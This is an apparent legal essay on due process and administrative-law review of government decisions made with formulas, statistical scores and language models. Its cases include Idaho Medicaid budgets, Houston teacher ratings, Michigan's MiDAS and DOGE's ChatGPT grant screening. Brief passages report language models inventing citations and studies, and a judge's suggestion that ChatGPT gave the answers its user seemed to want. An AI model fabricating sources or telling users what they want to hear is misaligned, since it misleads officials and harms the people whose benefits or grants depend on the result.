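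Some of the former officials' arguments are also poorly suited to a court. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that in October Panetta and other former officials urged the full court to rehear the case, arguing in part that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI. If judges should not decide what the military needs, they should not decide what will keep the country ahead in AI either.

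A better argument for review is that the judges needed no military expertise for most of the work in these cases. Boasberg had to understand what a percentage referred to and read the column headings in a table. Garcia had to notice that an explanation was missing. Boasberg also argued that accuracy serves national security, because Congress wanted the list to identify companies that actually have military ties.

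The phrase "judicial management" also exaggerates what a company gains by winning. In WuXi's case, the government warned that an injunction might force it to buy services it did not want. Boasberg replied that this "confuses permission with compulsion," since any agency could still decline to hire WuXi. A ruling for Anthropic would interfere somewhat more with the Pentagon, because contractors could again build Claude into products for the military. The Pentagon could still prohibit that in particular contracts, but it would have to identify the ones where it mattered.

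Judges have no good way to answer questions such as how often a commander can tolerate a refusal during an attack, or how long the military can wait for a replacement. They can check that officials considered these questions and got the underlying facts right. If so, courts should accept the officials' answers, even if the judges would have been less cautious.

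## What is a person owed when an algorithm decides their case?

Chief Judge Boasberg caught the Pentagon's mistake about WuXi because he could read the web post that officials had misread. But when a state uses software to cut someone's benefits, that person often gets a new dollar amount and nothing to check it against. Such people have won due process rulings over disability care, teaching jobs and health coverage. The Constitution protected their benefit or job, the government did not explain the result, and they had no practical way to find the error. On such facts the *Mathews* factors usually favor the person, because the loss is serious, mistakes go uncorrected, and explaining the decision would burden the government little.

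### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who could otherwise live in an institution. Each year the state calculates how much it will spend on each person. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), an assessor visits the person and fills out a six-page form on needs such as help with eating and dressing. Software then starts with a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. One woman's calculation for 2011–12 began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

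Idaho had changed this formula in July 2011. According to the Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the state cut the starting sum, which had been $54,965.65, gave the answers different weights, and stopped counting a need for help with mobility. Many budgets fell that autumn, by as much as 42% according to the plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint*, which the ACLU of Idaho posted in 2019. The state sent each person a letter with the new figure but didn't explain why it had changed.

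The Ninth Circuit held that a lower budget deprived participants of property, because state law entitled them to services up to the value of their budgets. It rejected Idaho's argument that nobody had lost any property since each budget lasted only a year and anyone could appeal. The right to appeal did not excuse the letters' inadequate explanations, because people needed the reasons to prepare an appeal. The court required an explanation "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense."

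In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill examined the formula itself. The state had started with the records of 3,512 participants, discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and built the formula from 733. Its officials estimated that the formula set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of participants, or hundreds of the roughly 3,600 people in the program, but they had never checked the actual number. When staff still reviewed budgets on request, they raised 62% of those they reviewed. That figure overstates the problem somewhat, since people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask.

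The state replied that 733 records were enough for a valid statistical model and that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill pointed out that hundreds of people could lack the care they need even if the average participant had enough. He held that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process, a violation that a better letter would not have cured.

The appeals did not make up for the formula's errors either. An official could raise a budget only for "health and safety," which the state had never defined, and did not have to explain a refusal. About 859 participants had no guardian and no close relative living with them. Winmill ordered the state to write standards, give reasons, and find a competent person to help each participant before confirming a cut.

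### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical model from the software company SAS between 2011 and 2015. The model compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, to produce an index. If a teacher's students fell 3.2 points short of average growth and the standard error was 1.5, her index would be −2.13, which would put her in the lowest of five categories. If they fell 2.9 points short, it would be −1.93, and she would be one category higher.

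She could lose her job over the difference. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas wrote that the school district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. About a quarter of that group left in 2013–14. Nine teachers sued, along with their union of more than 6,100 members.

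Nobody outside SAS could check a score. The district did not audit the results, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them even with much more access than a teacher would have. The district also told teachers it would not promptly correct a mistake it knew about. Because the model compared teachers with one another, changing one score meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score.

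The judge relied on a 1982 case in which the government had fired two air traffic controllers over drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court held that cross-examining the laboratory's director was no substitute. The Houston teachers were arguably worse off, because a drug test at least measures something that another laboratory could detect.

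The district said a hearing officer could always ignore the score. The judge thought it "beggars belief" that an officer would disregard the number the district itself used to identify bad teachers. He let the procedural claim go to trial, and the district settled that October.

But the Houston judge rejected the teachers' argument that the model was too inaccurate to use. The Constitution lets a government use "blunt tools" as long as they bear some rational relation to a legitimate goal, and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlated with students' progress on tests. Winmill was much stricter about Idaho's formula, partly because he had detailed evidence of bad data and missing tests, while the Houston judge was considering whether value-added scores made sense as a policy. Still, a lawyer bringing a similar case would be safer arguing that her client cannot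 check the result than that the method is bad.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had obtained benefits by fraud. The agency programmed it with logic trees, or chains of if-then rules, rather than complicated statistics. According to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), people were found to have committed fraud if they failed to return a questionnaire or picked certain multiple-choice answers.

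People fail to return forms for many innocent reasons. They may have moved, or found a job and stopped reading letters about unemployment. But under Michigan's rules at the time, a person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount. Someone who had received $3,000 would owe $15,000, which the state could take from wages and tax refunds.

A state review covering October 2013 to August 2015 found that 93% of these automated fraud findings were wrong, Courthouse News reports. It identified at least 20,000 people whom the state had wrongly accused. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number at about 40,000. For due process, the error rate among fraud findings is more useful than the error rate across all unemployment claims, because it shows how likely a person facing the penalty was to be innocent.

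In *Cahoo*, several of these people sued state officials and contractors in federal court. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit denied the officials qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The trial judge later found that MiDAS had sent deficient notices and questions, while the system it replaced had sent adequate ones, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. But in 2023 a divided appeals panel held that the agency's leaders did not have to face a jury, as Ferguson (2023) reported in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*. The panel still sharply criticized the system.

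Claimants did better in *Bauserman*, a state case against the agency itself. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek money from the state for violations of Michigan's constitution, and the agency agreed to a $20 million settlement.

The MiDAS case shows that an automated decision can be disastrous even when anyone could understand the rule behind it. "You did not return the form" is a clear reason but very poor evidence of fraud, and an employee who read the file before the state imposed a penalty could have noticed that.

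### Tennessee's Medicaid system

In March 2019, Tennessee began using a new computer system, TEDS, to decide who qualified for TennCare, its Medicaid program. TennCare covers about 1.7 million people under dozens of categories, each with its own rules. Some categories are obscure, such as the one for certain people who used to receive federal disability payments and would still be eligible without later cost-of-living increases in their Social Security. A system that doesn't check such a category will reject people who are entitled to coverage.

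In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found after a five-day trial that programming errors and design defects had kept TEDS, the state's Medicaid eligibility system, from consistently checking every eligibility category. He also concluded that the state had ignored information it already held. Yet the state told people in letters that it had considered all the rules and facts, and it cited a 95-page collection of regulations to justify ending their coverage.

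Someone who suspected a mistake then had to persuade TennCare that there was a "valid factual dispute" before getting a hearing. This was close to impossible when the software had never considered the right category, because the person would have had to find that category in the regulations and work out that TEDS had skipped it. Crenshaw held that this policy violated the Medicaid Act and due process. He also found a breach of disability law, because the neglected categories included ones for people with disabilities.

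The ruling covers nearly everyone who has lost TennCare coverage since March 19, 2019. The plaintiffs alleged that about 250,000 children had lost theirs over paperwork, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*. Crenshaw rejected some claims, including one the plaintiffs failed to prove, that the state had unlawfully taken more than 90 days to hold hearings.

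The people who sued in Idaho and Tennessee relied on the Medicaid Act as well as the Constitution, and the statutory claims have since become riskier. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that patients cannot sue to enforce the Act's provision on free choice of provider, as the Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* explains. That December the Tenth Circuit (2025) applied the same reasoning to another section of the Act. Neither case concerned the section on fair hearings. If courts extend the reasoning to that section, current recipients could still bring due process claims, but first-time applicants would have a harder time showing a property right in a benefit they have never received.

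### A secret score at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score calculated by a secret method when sentencing defendants. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a shooting. A program called COMPAS rated him as likely to reoffend, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the program's maker would not reveal how the program weighed his answers and criminal history.

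The court replied that Loomis could check the information that went into the program, and that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. It said judges could not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required each score to come with written warnings to the judge, including that the method is secret, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that studies have questioned whether it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.

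The Houston judge cited *Loomis* in a footnote and described Loomis's score as a "non-determinative factor." That distinction best reconciles the two rulings. A Houston teacher could lose her job because of her score, while Loomis had a lawyer, a hearing, and a judge who was supposed to base the decision on other grounds.

But the warnings are a weak safeguard. A judge who reads them knows to be careful, but not whether this particular score is wrong or how much to discount it. Checking the inputs would not reveal a mistake in the calculation, which was what worried the Houston judge. It is also odd to give a person less access to the evidence when the government wants to take away his liberty than when it wants to take his job.

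### When the vendor owns the evidence

Idaho called its methods trade secrets, but the ACLU of Idaho says a court ordered the state to publish its formulas. Disclosing the formulas was comparatively easy because the state controlled them, but a publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, owned a test that the state used to produce some of the inputs.

Assessors scored each participant in a 20-page booklet and copied the results onto worksheets by hand. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let people look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing. The publisher feared that copies would cost it sales and that people would rehearse their answers. Winmill thought these concerns were real but manageable, because the state could hand over only the pages needed to check the scores, and a protective order could limit what people did with them.

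This is a sensible compromise, because an error in addition will show up on the scoring pages and the publisher can keep selling the test. But it depends on the publisher's cooperation. Idaho later chose a different test, whose publisher would not let participants see the manual that tells assessors how to choose a rating. The state asked for an order keeping the manual from participants. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho refused in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2023). She wrote that without the manual, the assessment would remain "a black box" to the people it affected.

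By then the publisher had declined to renew its contract, and it told the state it would not allow participants to have the manual "under any circumstances." Yet it was selling the manual on its public website. Dale suggested that the state could instead provide independent assessors who had access to the manual and could testify for participants.

The Houston judge dealt differently with a vendor that would not disclose its secrets. The district argued that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing them. The judge agreed, but said the secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights either. If the secrets and the rights were incompatible, he said, the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact."

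That answer is better than the one in *Loomis* because it makes the government, which chose the product, bear the consequences of secrecy. An agency can usually avoid the problem by requiring bidders to let people see the material behind their own results. It has much less leverage once thousands of decisions depend on the vendor's software.

### Technological due process

The law professor Danielle Citron anticipated much of this in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She described a Colorado benefits system in which programmers had mistranslated more than 900 rules into code. The programmers had in effect changed the state's policy without the public notice and comment that changing the written rules might have required.

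Citron proposed that automated systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that an agency can tell people why it ruled against them. She recommended teaching hearing officers that people tend to trust computers too much, and requiring them to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's result. She also wanted agencies to test their systems and let outsiders inspect the code. Courts applying *Mathews*, in her view, should consider the benefit to everyone whose case the software decides. Hiring an expert to examine the software looks far too expensive when one person's food assistance is at stake, but finding a flaw may help all the others.

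An audit trail would have helped a great deal in Tennessee, where it could have shown which categories TEDS had checked. It would have helped less in Michigan, because it would have correctly recorded that a person did not return a form and that the rules treated this as fraud.

The usual reply is that human decisions are opaque too. Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that agencies should compare a system with the human decisions it would replace, not with an ideal. Officials get tired, treat similar cases differently, and cannot fully explain their own judgments. There is good evidence that software can sometimes do better. Using data on New York City bail decisions, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that an algorithm could have reduced the number of defendants jailed by up to 42% without any increase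 in crime. But the advantage varies by tool. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS predicted reoffending about as accurately as people recruited online who had no criminal justice training.

This is a strong argument against banning automated decisions, but a weak one against explaining them. A more accurate system still makes mistakes, and the people affected need a way to contest them. At a hearing, they can ask a caseworker what he read and how he reached his conclusion. Houston had nobody who could answer those questions about a score. The argument also assumes that someone has measured the software's accuracy, which Idaho had never done.

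Software can also spread a mistake to more cases and make it harder to notice. Suppose one of an office's 50 caseworkers wrongly treats every unreturned form as fraud. The mistake affects about 2% of the office's cases, and a colleague may notice that this caseworker's results look strange. If the agency puts the same mistake into software, it affects every case, and staff have no differing results to compare.

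### From formulas to language models

All of these systems used fixed rules or conventional statistics. The best-known ruling on a government decision made with a language model concerns canceled grants. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting office, used ChatGPT to identify humanities grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The government then ended more than 1,400 grants. According to Bloomberg (2026), one staffer testified that he had not defined "DEI" for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term.

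Judge Colleen McMahon ruled against the government on May 7, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) reports that she found the terminations unconstitutional and beyond DOGE's authority. The plaintiffs had relied on free speech and equal protection, so the case is not a precedent on notices and hearings. Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) quotes her as answering one of the government's arguments by saying that it could not escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT," its "chosen instrument." That answer would still apply to a benefits case.

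A person's claim to her benefits, and to reasons she can answer when they are reduced, does not depend on what kind of software the state used, but the software does affect how the state can supply those reasons. Idaho could have printed its whole formula on a few pages, so that a participant could see how each answer affected her budget. A language model has no list showing how much each answer counts. If Idaho gave one the assessor's notes and asked for a budget, it could produce $27,000 and a fluent explanation, but the explanation might not describe what had actually determined the figure.

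Publishing the model's internal numbers would not help the participant either. She would learn more from the instructions the state gave the model, the documents it processed, and its full output. Most of that belongs to the state rather than the vendor, so trade secrecy should be less of an obstacle than it was in Houston, unless the vendor wrote the instructions.

With those materials, her lawyer could also run the case again. If 20 runs on the same file produced budgets between $22,000 and $31,000, that would be strong evidence that the original figure was arbitrary. The lawyer could also alter one fact, such as the participant's need for help at night, and see whether the budget changed. Houston's teachers could not run tests like these. The tests are possible only if the state has saved the exact instructions and documents and can still run the same version of the model. A state that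 deletes the output, as Special Operations Command planned to do with its AI reviews of bids, would leave participants in much the same position as the air traffic controllers whose samples were gone.

Unlike a fixed formula, a language model can also invent facts, as TRAX says happened with its bid. A model might summarize a 300-page medical file and wrongly add that the patient can dress herself. A letter stating the specific facts behind the decision would expose that mistake, as it would have exposed the mix-up over Maria Lopez's wages. A letter helps much less when the facts are right but the model has given them too little weight.

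Agencies often say that an employee made the final decision. Courts should ask, as the Houston judge did, what the employee could realistically do. Someone with two minutes to review a 300-page file will nearly always accept the model's answer. A high rate of agreement does not prove that the review is meaningless, since the model may usually be right. But if the employee approves 990 of 1,000 proposed cuts and half of those later appealed turn out to be wrong, the review is catching few errors.

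The same technology could make it cheaper to explain decisions properly. Tennessee sent people a citation to 95 pages of rules, partly because writing a separate explanation for everyone takes a lot of work. A language model could draft a letter naming the rule, the income figure and the missing document, and an employee could check it against the file. That weakens the argument that individual explanations cost too much.

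For now, a state would be much safer using a language model to find facts than to decide what they are worth. The model could locate the page where a doctor says a patient needs help at night, an employee could confirm it, and a published formula could set the budget. The patient could then check the page and the arithmetic.

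## How do courts test reasoning that came from a model?

A person whose care budget falls wants to know what happened in her own case, but companies and advocacy groups that sue federal agencies often raise the broader question of whether the agency could reasonably rely on a model at all. Judges have dealt with that question since the 1970s, mostly in disputes over pollution and safety rules, because agencies use computer models to forecast what they cannot measure.

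### When a model is too simple

Every model leaves things out, so a challenger cannot win just by showing that a model is imperfect. The D.C. Circuit asks whether the model has a rational relationship to what it represents. The agency must also explain its assumptions and answer specific criticism of them.

In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a court upheld a pollution standard that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set with the help of a computer model. The EPA had to decide how much sulfur dioxide new coal-burning power plants must remove from their smoke. It used a model of the electricity industry to forecast costs, fuel use and emissions under several possible standards. Environmental groups wanted a stricter standard and challenged the forecasts. The court acknowledged that such models are "subject to manipulation," but the EPA had published its assumptions, considered comments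 and admitted what it did not know. The court also insisted that responsibility for the decision stay "with the agency rather than the computer."

In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the EPA lost a case over its decision to list MDI, a chemical used in polyurethane foam, as a high-risk air pollutant. The agency had used a general-purpose model of how pollutants spread, which treated MDI as a gas although it is solid at ordinary outdoor temperatures. Manufacturers had pointed this out, but the EPA never adequately explained why the model would still give a sensible estimate. The court found no rational relationship between the model and the way MDI behaves. It added that the more rigidly an agency applies a model, the more closely judges will examine evidence that the model fits poorly.

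That last point matters for machine learning, where software finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Suppose Northgate trained its fraud software mostly on applications from large grain farms, and the farm-lending agency also uses it on vegetable growers, whose incomes vary more from month to month. The software wrongly flags 3% of honest grain farmers and 20% of honest vegetable growers. If the agency uses the flags only to choose which files an employee reads first, it can probably defend the software as a rough sorting tool. If it rejects every flagged application, its position is much like the EPA's with MDI.

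### Showing the public how a model works

When an agency writes a regulation, the APA usually requires it to publish a proposal and consider public comments. People cannot comment usefully on a model if the agency hides how it works. The D.C. Circuit enforced this duty in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2007), a case about how long truckers may drive.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration had issued a rule that let truckers drive 11 hours a day, up from the traditional 10, and start a new working week after 34 hours off. It used a model of how fatigue affects crashes to weigh the rule's costs and benefits. The agency changed how the model handled long hours at the wheel but did not reveal the new method until it issued the final rule. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said it would have criticized the method if it had known.

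The court found that the agency had disclosed its method too late for anyone to comment and, separately, that it had not adequately explained important parts of the calculation even in the final rule. The court canceled both the 11-hour limit and the 34-hour restart. An agency could therefore publish its model on time and still lose for explaining it poorly.

For a machine learning model, useful disclosure would cover what the model predicts, which past cases the developers trained it on, and how often it was wrong when tested on new ones. For a language model, commenters would also need the agency's instructions to the model and the exact version used, because changing either can change the answers.

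But the APA exempts rules about loans, grants, benefits and contracts from its comment requirement. Unless another law requires comments, the farm-lending agency could adopt Northgate's fraud model without seeking public comment. Many of the government's most likely uses of AI fall within that exemption.

An agency might also use a language model to read public comments. Suppose 40,000 people comment on a trucking rule, and the model sorts the comments into 60 themes but overlooks a brake engineer's detailed warning. An agency must respond to significant comments, so it could lose in court for ignoring the warning, and blaming the software would not help its defense.

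### How ChatGPT screened the humanities grants

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case about canceled humanities grants, McMahon (2026) used spreadsheets, emails and testimony to reconstruct in unusual detail how officials used a language model.

Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) first rated grants made under President Biden by how closely they related to DEI and similar topics. Justin Fox of DOGE then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as unrelated. He pasted each grant's short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation under 120 characters. Neither Fox nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

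ChatGPT labeled a project to digitize old radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra as related to DEI, on the ground that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity. It gave the same label to a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but not to one for veterans in West Texas. The government ended 1,057 grants as DEI-related.

This process would probably fail ordinary APA review. Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity, but DOGE counted that quality against applicants. The two answers about veterans are also hard to reconcile. But McMahon did not decide the APA claims, because the Supreme Court's 2025 emergency orders on canceled grants had made it doubtful that a district court could hear them. She ruled on other grounds, and the use of ChatGPT mattered more to some of them than to others.

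| Claim | Ruling | What ChatGPT had to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE had no legal authority | The grantees won, because Congress gave power over the grants to the NEH's chair | Very little; DOGE would have lacked authority even if its staff had read every application |
| Free speech | The grantees won, because officials ended grants over views they disliked and over ties to the Biden administration | The question and answers were evidence of the officials' purpose |
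| Equal protection | The grantees won, because officials used race, religion, sex and other protected traits to choose grants | Many of ChatGPT's explanations relied on those traits, and officials adopted them |
| Arbitrary action under the APA | Not decided | Left open |

The judge rejected the government's attempt to blame ChatGPT because, once officials adopt an AI system's classifications, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes." Fox had chosen the tool, written the question and copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel. The government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with a "yes" from ChatGPT and kept the grant.

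This is the ruling's most important holding about AI. It does not depend on how ChatGPT works, so it should apply well beyond grants, but only where the government adopts the model's answers. If Fox had read the applications and rejected half of ChatGPT's answers, the government would still have been responsible for the half he kept, but it would have had a better argument that he had used his own judgment.

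She also suggested that ChatGPT might have supplied reasons because it inferred that Fox wanted them. That is plausible, since language models often give users the answers they seem to want, but nobody had tested it and her decision did not depend on it.

Automation also made it easier for the grantees to sue as a group. The government said the court would have to examine each grant separately to see whether it really concerned DEI. McMahon disagreed, because officials had put the grants through a common process and a DEI label led to cancellation whether or not it was accurate. If an agency uses one unlawful prompt to make a thousand decisions, a single case can challenge all of them.

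### Do prompts and outputs belong in the record?

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete administrative record. None of them mentioned AI or explained how officials had chosen the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to add to the record and let the grantees seek more evidence. She said the record had to include everything the decision-makers had "directly or indirectly considered." About 3,700 more documents followed, including the first to describe the use of ChatGPT.

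The judge later left the APA claims undecided, but this order applied the APA's rules on the administrative record. Its logic is sound, because a judge cannot tell whether an agency's stated reason is the real one without seeing how the agency made its decision. The 27 documents alone would have suggested that the NEH had simply reviewed its own grants.

An agency could object that a chatbot conversation is like a rough draft. The D.C. Circuit held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that documents showing internal agency deliberations are not ordinarily part of the administrative record. That rule should protect some uses of AI from disclosure. If a trucking official asks a language model to shorten a paragraph, the exchange is part of drafting, and a court has little reason to see it.

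Fox's prompts were different because they set the test for choosing grants, and the model's answers became the stated reasons. Courts should treat such material as part of the record even if an official typed it in the same chat window he uses for drafting. Mixed conversations will be harder. An official might ask for a summary of the evidence, argue with the model about it, and then ask for a recommendation. The summary looks like evidence, but the argument looks like deliberation. A judge could read the whole exchange privately and release the parts that supplied facts or criteria.

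None of this helps if the agency has deleted the exchange. In the NEH case, the prompts and answers survived because Fox kept them in spreadsheets. Officials also used the messaging app Signal, and some of their messages disappeared automatically. McMahon refused to impose sanctions because the grantees had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone meant to keep evidence from them. A challenger whose whole case depended on a deleted chat could more easily argue that the loss hurt it. But to get the strongest sanctions, such as a presumption that the chat was unfavorable to the government, it would still have to prove that someone meant to keep the chat from being used as evidence.

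### Has the official who signs made the decision?

Congress gave the NEH's chair authority over its grants. The cancellation letters carried the name of the acting chair, Michael McDonald, but he did not write them, and DOGE staff typed his signature. He had urged the staff to spare grants for which the spreadsheet gave no real connection to DEI, but they refused. "It's your decision," he wrote to Fox. He did not know that ChatGPT had produced many of the reasons. McDonald later testified that he was "the final decider," but he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not, and McMahon called his name on the letters "a fig leaf."

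Courts do not usually examine how an official reached a decision before signing it. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence, but said subordinates could sift and analyze it first. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the agriculture secretary about how he reached his decision. An official can therefore sign after reading a short summary, and a challenger can rarely ask how carefully he read it.

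A language model can probably prepare that summary too. But *Morgan* assumed competent subordinates, and an official who knows nothing about how the summary was made cannot judge whether to trust it. An official who knew that a model had written the summary and checked some of it against the originals would be in a much stronger position than McDonald.

The NEH ruling offers limited support for challenging automatic approvals, because McDonald lost control to Fox and Cavanaugh, not to ChatGPT. If he had been able to reject their list but had approved all of it after a ten-minute glance, the claim that DOGE had taken over his job would have been much weaker. The grantees would have had to argue that he acted arbitrarily, which is the question the judge left open.

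### Student records and the crime database

Bulk database matching is much simpler than a language model, but it raises a similar problem when officials act on the results without reviewing individual cases. Reason reports that in spring 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) checked about 1.3 million foreign students against a national crime database. The Migration Policy Institute says the search included minor matters such as traffic violations. ICE then terminated thousands of students' records in SEVIS, the system schools and the government use to track them. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the system helps the government act against people who violate the terms of their stay, so losing a record can be serious.

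At the *Patel v. Lyons evidentiary hearing* (2025), a government lawyer explained that ICE sent the matches to the State Department, which asked ICE to terminate certain records, and that ICE did so. Judge Ana Reyes summed this up as one email saying "here are the people" and another saying "get rid of them all."

Students sued around the country and mostly won. Judge Jeffrey White in California barred further terminations nationwide that May, finding that the government had acted "arbitrarily and capriciously," according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025). Judge Beckering in Michigan also blocked terminations, relying partly on the "torrent" of rulings from other courts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *B.K. v. Noem*. Both orders were preliminary, based on findings that the students would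 probably win their cases.

A later final judgment from South Dakota shows the error more clearly. Bloomberg Law (2026) reports that the court ruled for an Indian researcher whose record ICE had ended over a dismissed drunk-driving charge and a traffic violation. The government could not identify a regulation allowing it to end a record for those reasons.

That ground does not depend on the quality of the matching. In *Mashatti v. Lyons*, another student's case, the government called the result a "verified match" to a 2022 drunk-driving arrest, and both sides agreed on the basic facts. A perfect database would have produced the same match. ICE could use it to find out who had been arrested, but not to determine whether an arrest was a lawful reason to end someone's record.

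Judge Reyes came closer to condemning the process itself. "I think we all agree it was arbitrary and capricious," she said at a hearing, according to ABC News' *Judge blasts Trump administration's student visa terminations as 'arbitrary and capricious'* (2025), but her remark was not a holding. In another Washington case, a judge restored student Mansi Reddy Bushireddy's status and strongly criticized the government's treatment of students generally, Law & Crime reports.

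A Massachusetts case could produce a more direct ruling on bulk matching. After the database search, the government ended student records and also revoked many students' visas. Courts are reluctant to review individual visa decisions, but the plaintiffs challenged the general policy of revoking visas because of database matches. Judge Saris let that claim proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal*. She also ruled that ICE's change of course on student records did not make the case moot, because ICE could reverse itself again and the State Department had not restored the visas. She had not yet decided whether the policy was lawful.

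AIP, a federation of physics organizations, says ICE has not resumed the mass terminations, but the State Department revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, mostly after encounters with the police. The department has not said whether it still acts on a simple database match.

### When the sources do not exist

A language model can also support a conclusion with a study or court case that it has made up. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that a White House commission's report on children's health cited studies that did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. The report would have been hard to challenge in court because it did not itself change anyone's legal rights.

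In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court reviewed a trial judge's order that refused to reopen a divorce case and cited two nonexistent cases. The appeals court suspected that the husband's lawyer had used AI to draft the order. It threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. It did not have to establish where the citations came from, because nonexistent cases cannot support an order.

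If an agency rule contained a false citation, a federal court would probably ask whether the agency's remaining evidence and reasons could support the decision, much as Chief Judge Boasberg did when the Pentagon misread WuXi's shareholding. If one of 80 studies in a trucking rule does not exist and the other 79 support the same conclusion, the agency can plausibly call the mistake harmless. But the rule should fail if the invented study is the only source for the claim that an extra hour of driving is safe.

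Even one invented study may mean that nobody read the sources. A challenger should check the other 79, because a real study the agency misdescribed is just as useless and much harder to spot.

### Is a correlation a reason?

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the law professor Cary Coglianese and his coauthor David Lehr argue that agencies can lawfully use machine learning under existing law if they define its goal carefully and check that it works. Their *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) adds that an agency must give adequate reasons but need not explain everything that happens inside an algorithm. The agency can explain what the algorithm is meant to achieve, what data it uses, and how well it performed in tests. Courts already defer to agencies on technical questions like these.

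The main objection is that good predictions do not always justify a decision. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) points out that a model may rely on patterns that make no sense to people even when fully visible. Disclosing such a pattern does not show whether it is a fair or lawful basis for a decision.

Suppose the farm-lending agency finds that 30% of applications submitted between midnight and 4 a.m. are fraudulent, compared with 2% of the rest, and nobody knows why. The agency could reasonably investigate the night-time applications first, because it would find far more fraud that way. But if the law lets it reject an application only when the applicant has lied, the time of submission is not enough to reject one. Seven in ten of the night-time applicants are honest, and some may apply then because they work all day.

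Coglianese and Lehr are therefore right about decisions that the law lets an agency base on a prediction, such as whom to inspect. The objection is stronger when the agency must find that a particular person did something, or that one thing causes another. A trucking agency might learn that drivers who use a certain phone app crash more often. Before banning the app, it would need evidence that the app contributes to the crashes, because drivers on dangerous routes may prefer it. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge that machine learning does not generally show what causes what.

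Fox's screening would fail even their test. He did not define DEI, and nobody measured how often ChatGPT's answers were right. The NEH could have written a definition, asked two experienced employees to classify 100 grants independently, and compared their answers with the model's. That would have caught the Boston Pops mistake. The cancellations would still have been unlawful, because the government had no right to punish the views it was screening for, even if it identified them accurately.

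## Can the decision to deploy an AI system itself be challenged?

The humanities grantees challenged a whole screening process in a single lawsuit, but only after the government had canceled their grants. Suppose an association of vegetable growers instead sues the farm-lending agency on the day it starts using Northgate's fraud software. The growers expect the software to flag honest members and want a judge to stop the agency before that happens. A federal court would probably dismiss their case without considering whether the software works.

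### Suing before the software hurts anyone

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. An incorrect computer record may not be enough. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had labeled 8,185 people as potential matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could seek damages for the label, because the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm from it. On that reasoning, a farmer whom Northgate's software has flagged could not sue until the agency did something with the flag, such as delaying her loan.

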